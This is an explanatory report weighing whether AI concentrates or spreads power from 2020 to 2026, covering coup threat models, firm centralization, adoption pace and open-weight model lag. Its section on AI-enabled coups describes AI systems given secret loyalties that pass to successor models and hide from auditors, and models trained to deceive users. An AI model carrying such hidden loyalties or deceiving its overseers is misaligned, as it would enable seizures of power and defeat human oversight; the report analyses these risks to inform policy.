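# Does AI concentrate power or spread it? Two readings of the record from 2020 to 2026

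## The question, the terms and the two camps

Artificial intelligence (AI) reached a mass market in the early 2020s, and analysts disagree about how it will affect the distribution of power. Some expect it to concentrate power in a few companies or governments. Others expect it to spread through economies much as electricity and the internet did, giving many firms, countries and people a share of what it makes possible. The two groups seldom dispute the basic facts, but they interpret the same public record, from about 2020 to late 2026, differently.

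*Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, has evidence for both readings. It reports that many more companies make language models than two years earlier, and that prices are much lower. People who expect AI to spread power point to this wider choice of model makers and add that none of them keeps the lead for long. The brief also finds that a few firms supply most of the AI chips and most of the cloud computing (computing capacity that customers rent over the internet). People who expect AI to concentrate power focus on this finding, because all the model makers depend on those chips and data centers.

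The OECD calls the picture mixed. It is less concerned with how concentrated the market looks today than with whether it stays contestable, meaning that new firms can still enter and customers can still leave. Figures for 2026 alone cannot show whether it will.

### Power, and when its concentration is extreme

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. The actor can be a person, a company or a state. Power in this sense is partly relative, because it depends on how well others can resist. If every firm in a market gets the same new tool, each can produce more, but none is better able to overrule the rest.

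The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, define power more widely, as the ability to modify one's environment. By that measure, technology has made nearly everyone more powerful than their ancestors. A researcher at the group EuroSafeAI, in a post on the forum LessWrong titled *Extreme power concentration*, calls the wider notion "power-to" and the narrower one "power-over". The researcher thinks the two nearly coincide in politics, war and ideology, where one side's gain tends to be another's loss, but differ in the economy. A cheap model that lets a shopkeeper do legal research raises the shopkeeper's power-to but does little for their power over a landlord who has the same model. Some disagreements about AI are about which kind of power to measure. From here on, "power" has Weber's sense.

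The same post uses the sociologist Michael Mann's four sources of power, which are ideological, economic, military and political. People can convert one into another, as when a business owner funds a politician, but the four are often surprisingly independent. For example, a powerful FBI official may struggle to become rich or famous. So evidence that a company dominates a market doesn't show that it can command a government.

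Power was unequal long before AI. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem by a nonprofit that advises people on careers, notes that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and also that no company earns as much as 1% of the world's output. The worry is about a change far beyond that baseline. Stead and Hobbs set three conditions for calling AI-driven concentration extreme:

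- **Acquisition.** AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power. It might do so through sole access to the best models, through control of the hardware, or by adding AI to some advantage the actor already has.
- **Disempowerment.** The actor uses that power to severely disempower a majority of people. This can be political, economic or military, or it can work through control over what people know and believe.
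- **Entrenchment.** The new order sustains itself, and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Stead and Hobbs give the example of a ruler who no longer needs generals and officials, and so no longer has to fear them.

This is a high bar. A firm that sold nearly all the world's AI chips would partly meet the condition on acquisition and would meet neither of the others. 80,000 Hours sets the bar higher still, at a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future. By that standard, even a successful coup in a powerful country would be only a step towards concentrated power. Much of the evidence from 2020 to 2026 concerns acquisition, and applying it to the other two conditions requires further argument.

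### Models, compute and state capacity

A model is the trained program that an AI product runs on. Training sets the model's parameters, or weights, which are a very large collection of numbers. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached at a given date, so a model loses the label as better ones appear.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run, study or alter it on their own machines. Its maker may still keep the training data and code private, which is why "open-weight" and "open-source" are not quite the same. A closed model stays on computers that its maker controls or chooses, and customers reach it through the maker's product or interface. The maker can therefore raise the price, monitor its use or withdraw it. An open-weight model cannot be withdrawn after release. *Open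 Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a Microsoft open letter that supports such models and that many technology companies signed, concedes this. The AI company Anthropic, which is warier of them, makes the same point.

Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips. Developers need large amounts of it to train a model, and whoever runs the model needs more each time someone uses it. The OECD describes a supply chain in which chipmakers depend on specialised suppliers of materials and equipment, data center operators install the finished servers, and cloud providers sell access to AI developers. Open-weight models still depend on this chain. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) that open models only partly address the concentration of economic power, because training and running them also takes compute.

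State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, whether through administration, policing or war. A government that doesn't own a frontier model may still gain state capacity by using ordinary AI systems to do work that once took many officials.

### Three things called diffusion

Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use. In arguments about AI, people also use the word to mean the spread of access to models or the spread of power, and they switch between these meanings without noticing.

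Access to AI can spread faster than its use. Narayanan and Kapoor, who use "diffusion" for the growth of adoption across society, stress that even when a product is free to everyone from its first day, people need time to change how they work. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Someone could cite the first figure to show rapid diffusion or the second to show slow diffusion.

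People can lose power even as their access to AI and their use of it grow. Suppose every hospital in a small country comes to rely on one foreign company's model to read scans. If the company then doubles its price, or its government bans the export, the hospitals have no good alternative, and each year of successful adoption has weakened their position. Running an open-weight model on their own servers would make them less dependent on the company, though they would still have to buy the chips from someone.

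The example is invented, but the OECD describes the general case. Countries with weak AI industries can adopt the technology and become more productive, but they capture little of the profit from developing it and expose themselves to suppliers' pricing power, service interruptions and export controls. Stead and Hobbs include a similar outcome among their routes to concentrated power, in which a developer makes its AI widely available but still captures almost all of the economic benefit.

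Equal access to AI also does not guarantee equal power. A police force and the citizens it watches might have the same face-matching software, but only the police have the cameras, the identity records and the right to detain people.

Barnett (2024), in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, divides the subject differently, by who develops AI, who provides it as a service, and who controls what it does. In October 2024 Barnett judged that development was concentrating, services were consolidating, and control was fairly dispersed, since users decide what to do with the models. On this account, people who call AI concentrated and people who call it decentralised can both be right. But "control" here is closer to use than to power in Weber's sense, because a customer who chooses what to ask a model gains no say over its price, its rules or whether it is withdrawn.

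### Who belongs to each camp

This report groups views into two camps, concentration and diffusion. The first reads the record as a sign that AI will gather power in few hands. The second reads it as a sign that AI's capabilities, and the power they bring, will stay spread among many actors. Each label covers a family of views, not an organisation, and some of the people below would object to theirs.

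A small group forms the core of the camp that argues AI concentrates power. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the large-scale consequences of advanced AI, produces much of the camp's work. 80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, and Stead and Hobbs supplied the definition above. These three sources are not independent. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the profile for 80,000 Hours, is a researcher at Forethought, according to an 80,000 Hours interview with her, and Stead and Hobbs thank her for comments on their draft.

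People in the circle also disagree with one another. In *New 80k problem profile*, the post that announced the profile, Hadshar warns readers not to take it as a consensus view. Some of her colleagues worry about a handful of people in charge, while others would worry about thousands with unchecked power. Some expect deliberate seizures of power, while others think economic forces could empower the few without anyone intending it. Among those who fear a deliberate seizure, some picture the head of an AI company and others a head of state. The same evidence can bear differently on each of these fears. Falling prices for AI models might reassure someone who fears a company, but should be much less reassuring to someone who fears a president with a loyal automated army.

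The diffusion camp is larger and less unified. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects arrive over decades because people and institutions adapt slowly. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)* that the lead in AI changes hands often, that open-weight models follow closely, and that no company has turned a lead into faster progress. The camp also includes many well-funded advocates of open models. By August 3, 2026, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed the letter that Microsoft published. The signatories want AI to reach factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms, and they present open weights as a way to keep its gains from becoming concentrated.

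The signatories have interests of their own. Artzi observes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that the chip company Nvidia stands to gain when many customers train and run models and none grows strong enough to design its own chips. Nvidia signed the letter, as did Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which are among the largest owners of compute. A company can sincerely favour spreading models while profiting from concentrated hardware.

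### What people expect and what they want

*AI as Normal Technology* is mainly about pace. It is usually set against *AI 2027*, a scenario whose authors expect AI to transform the world within a decade. In the two teams' joint Asterisk article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual, year-on-year growth, while the *AI 2027* team expects progress to accelerate once AI automates AI research. *Understanding AI as a social technology*, an outside account published in Programmable Mutter, also finds that the debate centres on speed and on whether superintelligent AI will pursue its own agenda. Who ends up with power is a separate question, because a technology could take forty years to spread and still leave a few firms in command.

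Narayanan and Kapoor list concentration of power among the serious risks of AI, alongside mass surveillance and democratic backsliding, and argue that such risks matter more than catastrophic ones if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They leave military AI out of their analysis. They belong in the diffusion camp because they reject the idea of a sudden leap in AI that could put one developer beyond everyone else's reach. Their essay is much weaker evidence that power will stay spread if nobody acts to spread it than it is evidence against such a leap.

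Three sources want power over AI to be spread but don't assume it will be, though their recommendations are easy to mistake for forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend making powerful AI widely available as a defence against concentration. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, calls for an open research commons because frontier AI is concentrating in a few private companies. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence*, adapted from a speech to the European Parliament in January 2026, gives a similar warning from a competition policy perspective.

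A few arguments, however, point to benefits of concentration. 80,000 Hours describes the argument that a sole developer of AI would have no rival pressing it to skimp on safety. It does not find this argument decisive, because there are other ways to manage the risk and a struggle to become the sole developer would bring its own dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor see a policy dilemma, because guarding against an uncontrollable superintelligence would call for central control, while guarding against people who use AI for their own ends calls for dispersing control.

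The labels fit Amodei poorly. According to Fortune, he believes AI naturally tends to concentrate economic power, but regards this as very different from a future with only one or a few companies. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, he agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition for at least some uses, but doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He most fears that an authoritarian government will use AI for permanent military superiority or for repression. To prevent this, he would keep powerful chips out of China, limiting the spread of compute to stop a concentration of power.

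The camps are closer than their names suggest. 80,000 Hours devotes a section of its profile to the possibility that power stays distributed by default, and concedes that extreme concentration is "far from guaranteed". It claims only that the probability is high enough to be very concerning. Someone who thinks power will most likely stay spread out could accept all of this. The camps still disagree about how large the probability is and how much any given fact should change that estimate.

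Most of the argument is about eight bodies of evidence: the release of open-weight models, the ownership of chips and data centers, prices and the number of model makers, how people use AI, the models that companies have kept from the public, the US government's disputes with Anthropic, policing in China, and the automation of AI research. For each, this report gives the agreed facts, then each camp's interpretation, then the replies. The camps often interpret the facts differently because each starts from its own account of how AI turns into power.

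## Why one camp expects concentration and the other expects diffusion

Those who expect AI to concentrate power start from the fact that even a dictator relies on soldiers, officials and a working population, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could end this dependence, allowing a very small group, or even one person, to seize a state and hold on to it.

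### Replacing the people rulers depend on

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson described how coups work without AI. He drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that plotters have to convince soldiers that everyone else has already accepted the new regime, but don't have to win over most of the army. So they capture a radio station and announce victory, and when nobody openly resists, the announcement becomes believable. The rest of society can still influence what happens afterwards. In Ghana, one military government faced such widespread discontent that it handed power back to a more democratic one. An elected leader who dismantles the checks on his own office, as happened in Venezuela, needs helpers throughout the process and has to give them a justification they can accept.

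An AI system that could do a soldier's or an official's job would not need such persuasion. Forethought identifies three risk factors, the most direct of which is singular loyalty, where AI workers openly obey one leader. A head of state might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow his orders. The robots' makers might then train them to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority.

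AI systems could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company could order its AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would build it into their successors, and an army could eventually buy models that had it. In 2025 developers could already train models to deceive users about their intentions, but the deception was basic and easy to detect.

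The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people control AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning, persuading or hacking. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, if it were as efficient as the brain. The risk factors reinforce one another. For example, someone with exclusive access to the best AI could hide an AI's secret loyalty from auditors with weaker tools.

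All of this requires AI far more capable than that of 2025, as Forethought acknowledges. Singular and secret loyalties also require governments and armies to give such systems real responsibility, which is probably the weakest part of the argument. A legislature that sees the danger can refuse to buy the robots, or insist that they put the law above any one person. Forethought expects this scrutiny but replies that leaders will push hard for obedient systems, that nobody can easily specify what a machine should do when authorities disagree about the law, and that a war could rush the decision.

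Forethought adds that a plotter might need only part of the army, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups. Davidson told Filan that it would be enough for 10% of the machines to be secretly loyal to the plotter if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. But whether the 90% would do nothing depends on how people design them. Human soldiers often stay passive because they can't tell what their comrades think. Machines could have standing orders to defend the elected government, and the plotter's 10% would then have to fight the rest.

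Spreading good models widely would help with only some of this. Forethought accepts that if everyone had the same capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because others could keep it in check. Wide access therefore addresses the problem of exclusive access, but it does little about singular loyalty, because a president whose robots obey him doesn't need better AI models than his citizens have.

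### How a lead could grow

Forethought gives three reasons to expect fewer companies at the frontier. First, training costs are rising. Forethought cites Cottier and colleagues (2024), who estimated that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Second, governments may merge projects for security. Third, the first developer whose AI can do AI research might pull away from its rivals. A developer with a big enough lead could protect it by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or even sabotaging them.

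Power could also concentrate within each company. In 2025 many employees could use the newest models, and the public got restricted versions some months later. Forethought expects companies to tighten access as models become more dangerous, and chief executives to exempt themselves. If AI replaces the researchers, fewer people will need access, and fewer will be able to notice misuse.

The argument from cost is incomplete, because setting a new record can become more expensive while matching last year's record becomes cheaper. The value of a few months' lead also matters, and it depends on the pace of progress. Suppose one company is six months ahead and some measure of ability doubles every year. The leader is then about 1.4 times as capable as its follower. If ability doubled every month instead, the same six-month lead would make it 64 times as capable. These numbers are only illustrative,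 but they show why the camp that expects concentration cares so much about automated AI research, though the evidence for it is still disputed. Without that acceleration, a lead stays roughly as useful as before.

Forethought also says that its argument doesn't depend on one company leading, because an executive or a senior official could abuse their position even if several companies were equally capable. This makes the argument more robust but harder to test, because a crowded market would not be strong evidence against it.

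### Who decides in a firm with branches

One economic argument that AI will concentrate power does not assume a coup or bad intent. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people with local experience, and much of it is tacit, or hard to put into words. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask what happens if AI can capture that knowledge and pass it to central decision-makers.

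Suppose a café chain has a headquarters and two branches, and one branch manager can spend a week learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat. No contract can specify this effort in advance, so her incentive to make it depends on the share of the profits she can bargain for later. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model divides the profits by the Shapley value, a formula that pays each party the amount it adds by joining, averaged over every order in which the parties could join. The dollar figures below are invented, but the weights come from the model.

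Suppose the manager owns her café. Her week of learning adds $60 to what she and headquarters can earn together, or $12 to what she could earn without headquarters. The formula gives the first figure a weight of one sixth and the second a weight of one half, so the week is worth $10 + $6 = $16 to her. She also gets a share of what all three parties earn together, but this share is the same whoever owns the cafés, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

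If headquarters owns both cafés, the manager has nothing to fall back on and the $6 disappears. Headquarters could then coordinate the two cafés, which might raise the value of her week from $60 to $108. But if only the other manager knows how to make the other café profitable, headquarters can't get this gain in a deal with her alone. Her week is then worth only $10 to her, so she has less reason to put in the effort, which is Hayek's case for leaving the café under her control.

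AI changes the result if it can turn what both managers know into data that headquarters can own. The $108 then becomes possible, and a sixth of it is $18, so central ownership beats the $16 she had before. In the model's notation, the coordination multiplier λ is 108/60, or 1.8, and local autonomy α is 12/60, or 0.2. Central ownership produces more in total whenever λ > 1 + 3α, which here means λ > 1.6. It can also produce more below that threshold, because owning the cafés gives headquarters a stronger reason to invest too.

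Headquarters also has to process all this information. If it can follow only K of its N branches, the condition becomes λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N+1)/(N−1)). With ten branches and α still at 0.2, λ must exceed about 2.5 if headquarters can follow five branches, but only about 1.24 if it can follow all ten. AI that reads more reports at once raises K, which makes central control easier to justify.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this in retail. In the 1980s a computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies told each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Nearly all of this happened before modern AI, though, and big chains had other advantages, such as bargaining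 power over suppliers. This history supports the claim that information technology can centralize decisions, but it doesn't show how much further AI will centralize them.

The chapter discusses several forces that work against centralization. Some knowledge is hard to record, especially knowledge about rare cases and things people sense on the spot. Signals take time to travel, so a Mars rover or a combat drone may have to act without waiting for instructions. Laws may require a human doctor or pilot, and people may want a human judge. Local decision-making may also work better in turbulent periods. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, but their forecast assumes AI will be able to do all human cognitive work.

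In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the published comment on the chapter, Goldfarb questions which way the knowledge will flow. In a franchise, much of the tacit knowledge is at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, while the local routines are already written down in a manual. AI could give franchisees access to that tacit knowledge. Goldfarb also cites Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025), who found that individuals with AI matched teams without it in an innovation challenge.

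The café example can accommodate this objection. If AI lets the manager forecast demand and manage stock by herself, her solo figure might rise from $12 to $24. Owning the café would then make her week worth $10 + $12 = $22, more than the $18 under headquarters. The outcome would depend on how much the chain gained from the manager's investment and how much it gained from headquarters' investment. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention that knowledge can flow downward, but expect coordination to matter more where the branches depend heavily on one another.

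In his chapter, Goldfarb says the case for decentralization depends entirely on "widespread access to transformative AI capabilities". He expects this access because computers, the internet and mobile phones all became cheap and common, and he sees no specific reason why AI should differ. He adds that competition among several models would limit the developers' own power. His examples of decentralization include the millions of small sellers on Amazon's marketplace and Shopify. These sellers make their own business decisions, but Amazon sets the fees on its marketplace and can remove sellers from it, so in Weber's sense much of the power stays with the platform.

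Neither the chapter nor the comment fully shows how centralization within firms would lead to concentrated power over society. The model has one headquarters and no rival chains, so it doesn't rule out fierce competition between centralized firms. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue separately that larger firms can lobby more effectively and that companies whose AI filters information become gatekeepers of public debate. Both arguments are plausible, but they depend on laws and institutions that the model leaves out.

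### Why inventions take decades to matter

The diffusion camp's best-developed theory starts with how technology is adopted. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods, such as language models, from building applications with them. People and firms can begin adopting those applications only after they are built. Different factors limit how fast each step can happen, so a breakthrough in methods doesn't change the economy equally suddenly.

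In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan matches these steps to different kinds of evidence. Benchmarks measure methods. "Uplift studies", which test whether a tool helps people with real work, measure applications. Surveys track early adoption, and economic indicators track the later stage in which organisations adapt. A record score on a mathematics test is therefore evidence about invention, but almost none about how offices have changed.

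Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little by adding electricity to their existing buildings. The gains came after they redesigned whole factories around the production line, which also meant giving workers more autonomy and changing hiring and training.

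Narayanan and Kapoor think AI faces similar obstacles. In high-stakes work, errors are harmful and hard to foresee. A sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In other work, much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so developers may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each firm.

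This last obstacle is the same tacit knowledge that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to extract. If they are right, headquarters can take over local decisions, and one of the main barriers to fast adoption also weakens. If AI can't extract it, branch managers keep their advantage and adoption stays slow. Much of the disagreement between the camps is about whether AI can extract this knowledge, and the answer may well differ between a supermarket and a hospital.

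The step from slow adoption to widely shared power is the weakest part of the diffusion argument. Slow change gives competitors time to catch up and governments time to respond, but does not guarantee that either will. The history of electrification explains why the gains took so long, but does not show who owned the power stations or what they could charge. Narayanan and Kapoor partly fill this gap by arguing that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost. But both points are about the ability to make models, and a company could lose its technical lead and still control the customers, the data or the chips.

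### Whether the fastest adopters set the pace

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replied to the essay in 2025. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones determine how quickly AI spreads. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their institution's involvement, even though hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis tool. It also cites a survey in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The group argues that general-purpose AI spreads easily because people can consult it much as they would a junior colleague.

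Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) answers that "deployment is not diffusion", since people may have access to a model and hardly use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. That is far below the other survey's 76%, but the two surveys asked different questions, and "clinical decisions" can cover anything from checking a dose to choosing a treatment.

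Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about average use across the economy. But the AI Futures Project also made a narrower point that matters more for power. Its scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, which can adopt AI before the average hospital does. AI companies face little regulation and are good at using their own products. In a survey of government employees, 51% used AI daily or several times a week. The US Defense Department had just signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies.

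Since power is partly relative, slow diffusion could make concentration worse. If an army or an AI company learned to use AI well in two years while most of society took thirty, the gap between them would be widest in the intervening years. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer does not fully address this possibility, and they leave military AI, one of the cases where it matters most, out of their analysis.

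Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI companies can't remove many of the limits on AI's power by improving their own models, because those limits lie outside the technology. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious. The AI Futures Project thinks a superintelligent system could help its owners overcome such obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one.

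The two camps also disagree about what AI could do better than people. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a later critique, counts both predictions as already false or soon to be. Forethought lists persuasion among the capabilities that could help someone seize power, so if the persuasion prediction is wrong, that would weaken more than the diffusion camp's claims about speed.

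### Whether restricting access concentrates power

Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "nonproliferation" for policies that try to limit who can have dangerous AI, such as export controls on chips, licences for building powerful models and bans on open-weight releases. They think such limits would be very hard to enforce, because rivals can reproduce the models and criminals can ignore the licences. They also expect the limits to do harm. With fewer models on the market, more products would depend on each one, so a flaw in one model could affect every product built on it. In the 2000s, for instance, computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. The limits would also leave only researchers at the remaining companies with the deep access that safety work requires.

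Konwinski, who takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously, likewise traces the concentration he warns of to restricting access in the name of safety.

The AI Futures Project disputes the claim about resilience. It asks whether a government that suddenly needed to tighten sanctions on terrorists would rather deal with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The group also says it doesn't want to ban open models while leaving large companies alone. It argues that most real proposals would restrict corporations or have countries agree to limits on what they build, and that these restrictions would reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of losing control of AI.

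These replies show that "restricting access" covers policies with opposite effects. Letting only three approved companies offer a powerful model protects them from competition, whereas stopping those companies from training anything more powerful limits their lead, provided the rule applies to all three. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strong against the first kind of rule and much weaker against the second, although companies may lobby to turn one into the other.

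The camp that expects concentration accepts much of the objection. Forethought expects developers to withhold their most dangerous capabilities for safety reasons, and lists this among the causes of concentration. It recommends sharing strong models with several independent parties so that no small group has sole access to them. Both camps think that restricted access can concentrate power. They differ more over whether the restrictions will hold and whether the danger justifies them.

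### What each argument predicts for 2020 to 2026

The two camps' arguments lead them to expect different things in some parts of the record. The table lists each expectation in its simplest form, though individual members of either camp would qualify several entries.

| What to look at | If power is concentrating | If power is spreading |
|---|---|---|
| Companies at the frontier | Their number falls as costs rise | New companies keep arriving and the lead changes hands |
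| Gap between leaders and followers | It widens as AI takes over AI research | It stays short or shrinks |
| The most capable models | Companies keep them back for longer and share them with fewer people | Others soon reproduce whatever a company withholds |
| Decisions inside firms | They move to headquarters where AI use is heavy | Local managers and small firms gain capabilities that once needed a large organisation |
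| Governments and armies | They use AI to replace people who could have refused an order | They adopt it slowly in high-stakes work, and people stay in charge |

Other facts fit both arguments equally well. Rapid progress on benchmarks fits both, since one camp predicts it and the other says it matters little by itself. Both camps would expect cheap products with hundreds of millions of users, because a company seeking to dominate a market wants as many customers as it can get, and a technology that is spreading widely also has many. Small productivity gains are compatible with both arguments too, because the largest effects the concentration camp predicts depend on AI that can replace whole workforces.

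The absence of any AI-enabled coup fits both views. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect institutions to keep control of a technology that arrives gradually, and Forethought considered the AI of 2025 far too weak for a coup. The close race in 2023 also counts only slightly against the concentration camp, which expects a lead to compound once AI does much of the work of AI research. A close race that continued for years after that point would be much stronger evidence against it.

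## Open-weight models from LLaMA to Kimi K3.1

The history of open-weight models tests two of these predictions: whether the gap between leaders and followers widens, and whether other developers soon reproduce what one company withholds. Both camps agree that the best closed models have nearly always been ahead and that someone has always published comparable weights later, after more than a year at first and after a few months by 2026. They disagree about how much those months matter.

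### Six years of catching up

In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to a closed language model called GPT-3. In September it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to the model itself. A month later the researchers Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed described a "de-democratization" of AI research. Their study of more than 170,000 conference papers found that large technology firms and elite universities were crowding out lower-ranked universities. They attributed this to unequal access to compute. On that evidence, the best models looked likely to stay with whoever could pay for them.

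Others reproduced GPT-3 within about two years. Meta released OPT in May 2022, and a large volunteer collaboration released BLOOM that July, according to *Open Language Models* by Nathan Lambert (2026), who helps build open models. In February 2023 Meta offered a better model, LLaMA, to researchers who applied for it. About a week later someone leaked the weights, and hobbyists began adapting them at home. In a memo leaked that May, a Google engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", or lasting advantage, because volunteers were doing for a few hundred dollars what the companies did for millions.

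The memo was premature. Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, compared Llama 2 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. On four tests from that period, scaled so that the era's best result counts as 100, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7 and Llama 2 averaged 39.9. OpenAI was already selling a stronger model, GPT-4.

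Meta's Llama 3.1 405B caught up a year later. The research group Epoch AI rated it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model of that summer. The tie lasted until September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, and American technology shares fell sharply before recovering.

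Over the following year, Chinese companies replaced Meta as the source of nearly every open-weight model that drew attention, according to *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026). One of them, Moonshot, announced Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days later because it had run out of computing capacity. Moonshot published the weights that month, so other companies could run K3 on their own machines. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, followed in October, and Moonshot published those weights on November 4. On December 1, Amazon released Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model in some time.

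### How researchers measure the lag

Capability lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open-weight model matching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it by counting back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or better score. The scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models.

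| Open-weight model | Maker | Weights public | Lag on that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | December 2026 | 175 days |

These figures measure the lag on the day an open model is released, when it is shortest. The lag then grows by one day each day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on December 3. The average lag across all days will therefore be longer than the average across release days.

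Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and measured how long it had been since the best closed model scored no higher. The average was four months. Over the same days, the best closed model scored an average of 8 points higher than the best open one, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. In late April, for instance, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 and the open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6.

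In October 2025, Epoch AI put the lag of open-weight models at 3.5 months, or 7 points. Epoch calls its newer estimate of four months slightly larger, but the two estimates are compatible with a lag that hardly changed. The older estimate's confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months, which includes four. Epoch also calculated the older estimate a little differently, and averaged it over almost three years, including the summer of 2024, when there was no gap.

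### Why eight points is not four months

The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gain of 8 points would take about seven months. Epoch's own estimate of the lag is four months.

Most of the difference comes from what Epoch counts as catching up. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculates them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. If the open model beats an earlier closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch counts it as having plausibly caught up. An open model can therefore count as level with a closed one that scores higher, as DeepSeek-V2 (125) did with GPT-4 (126) in Epoch's earlier study. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the gap grew from four months to six.

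That leaves about a month to explain. The figure of 14 points a year is a long-run average, but the closed frontier rises in jumps, with flat stretches between releases. Eight points in six months is a pace of 16 a year, close enough to the average that the jumps and some rounding could explain the difference. Eight points in four months would be 24 a year, much faster than the trend.

Six months is the better figure for how long ago a closed model reached the same score. The four-month figure uses a more lenient rule that allows for error in the scores, so with a noisier index, more models count as tied and the lag appears shorter. Anyone arguing that leads disappear quickly should probably quote both figures.

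### Why the choice of test matters so much

Two careful measurements of how far DeepSeek R1 lagged differ widely. In Raschka's data it was 130 days behind, counting from the day OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Cloutier and colleagues used a different set of tests and found R1 still 12 points short. By their count, an updated R1 closed the gap only in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview's release.

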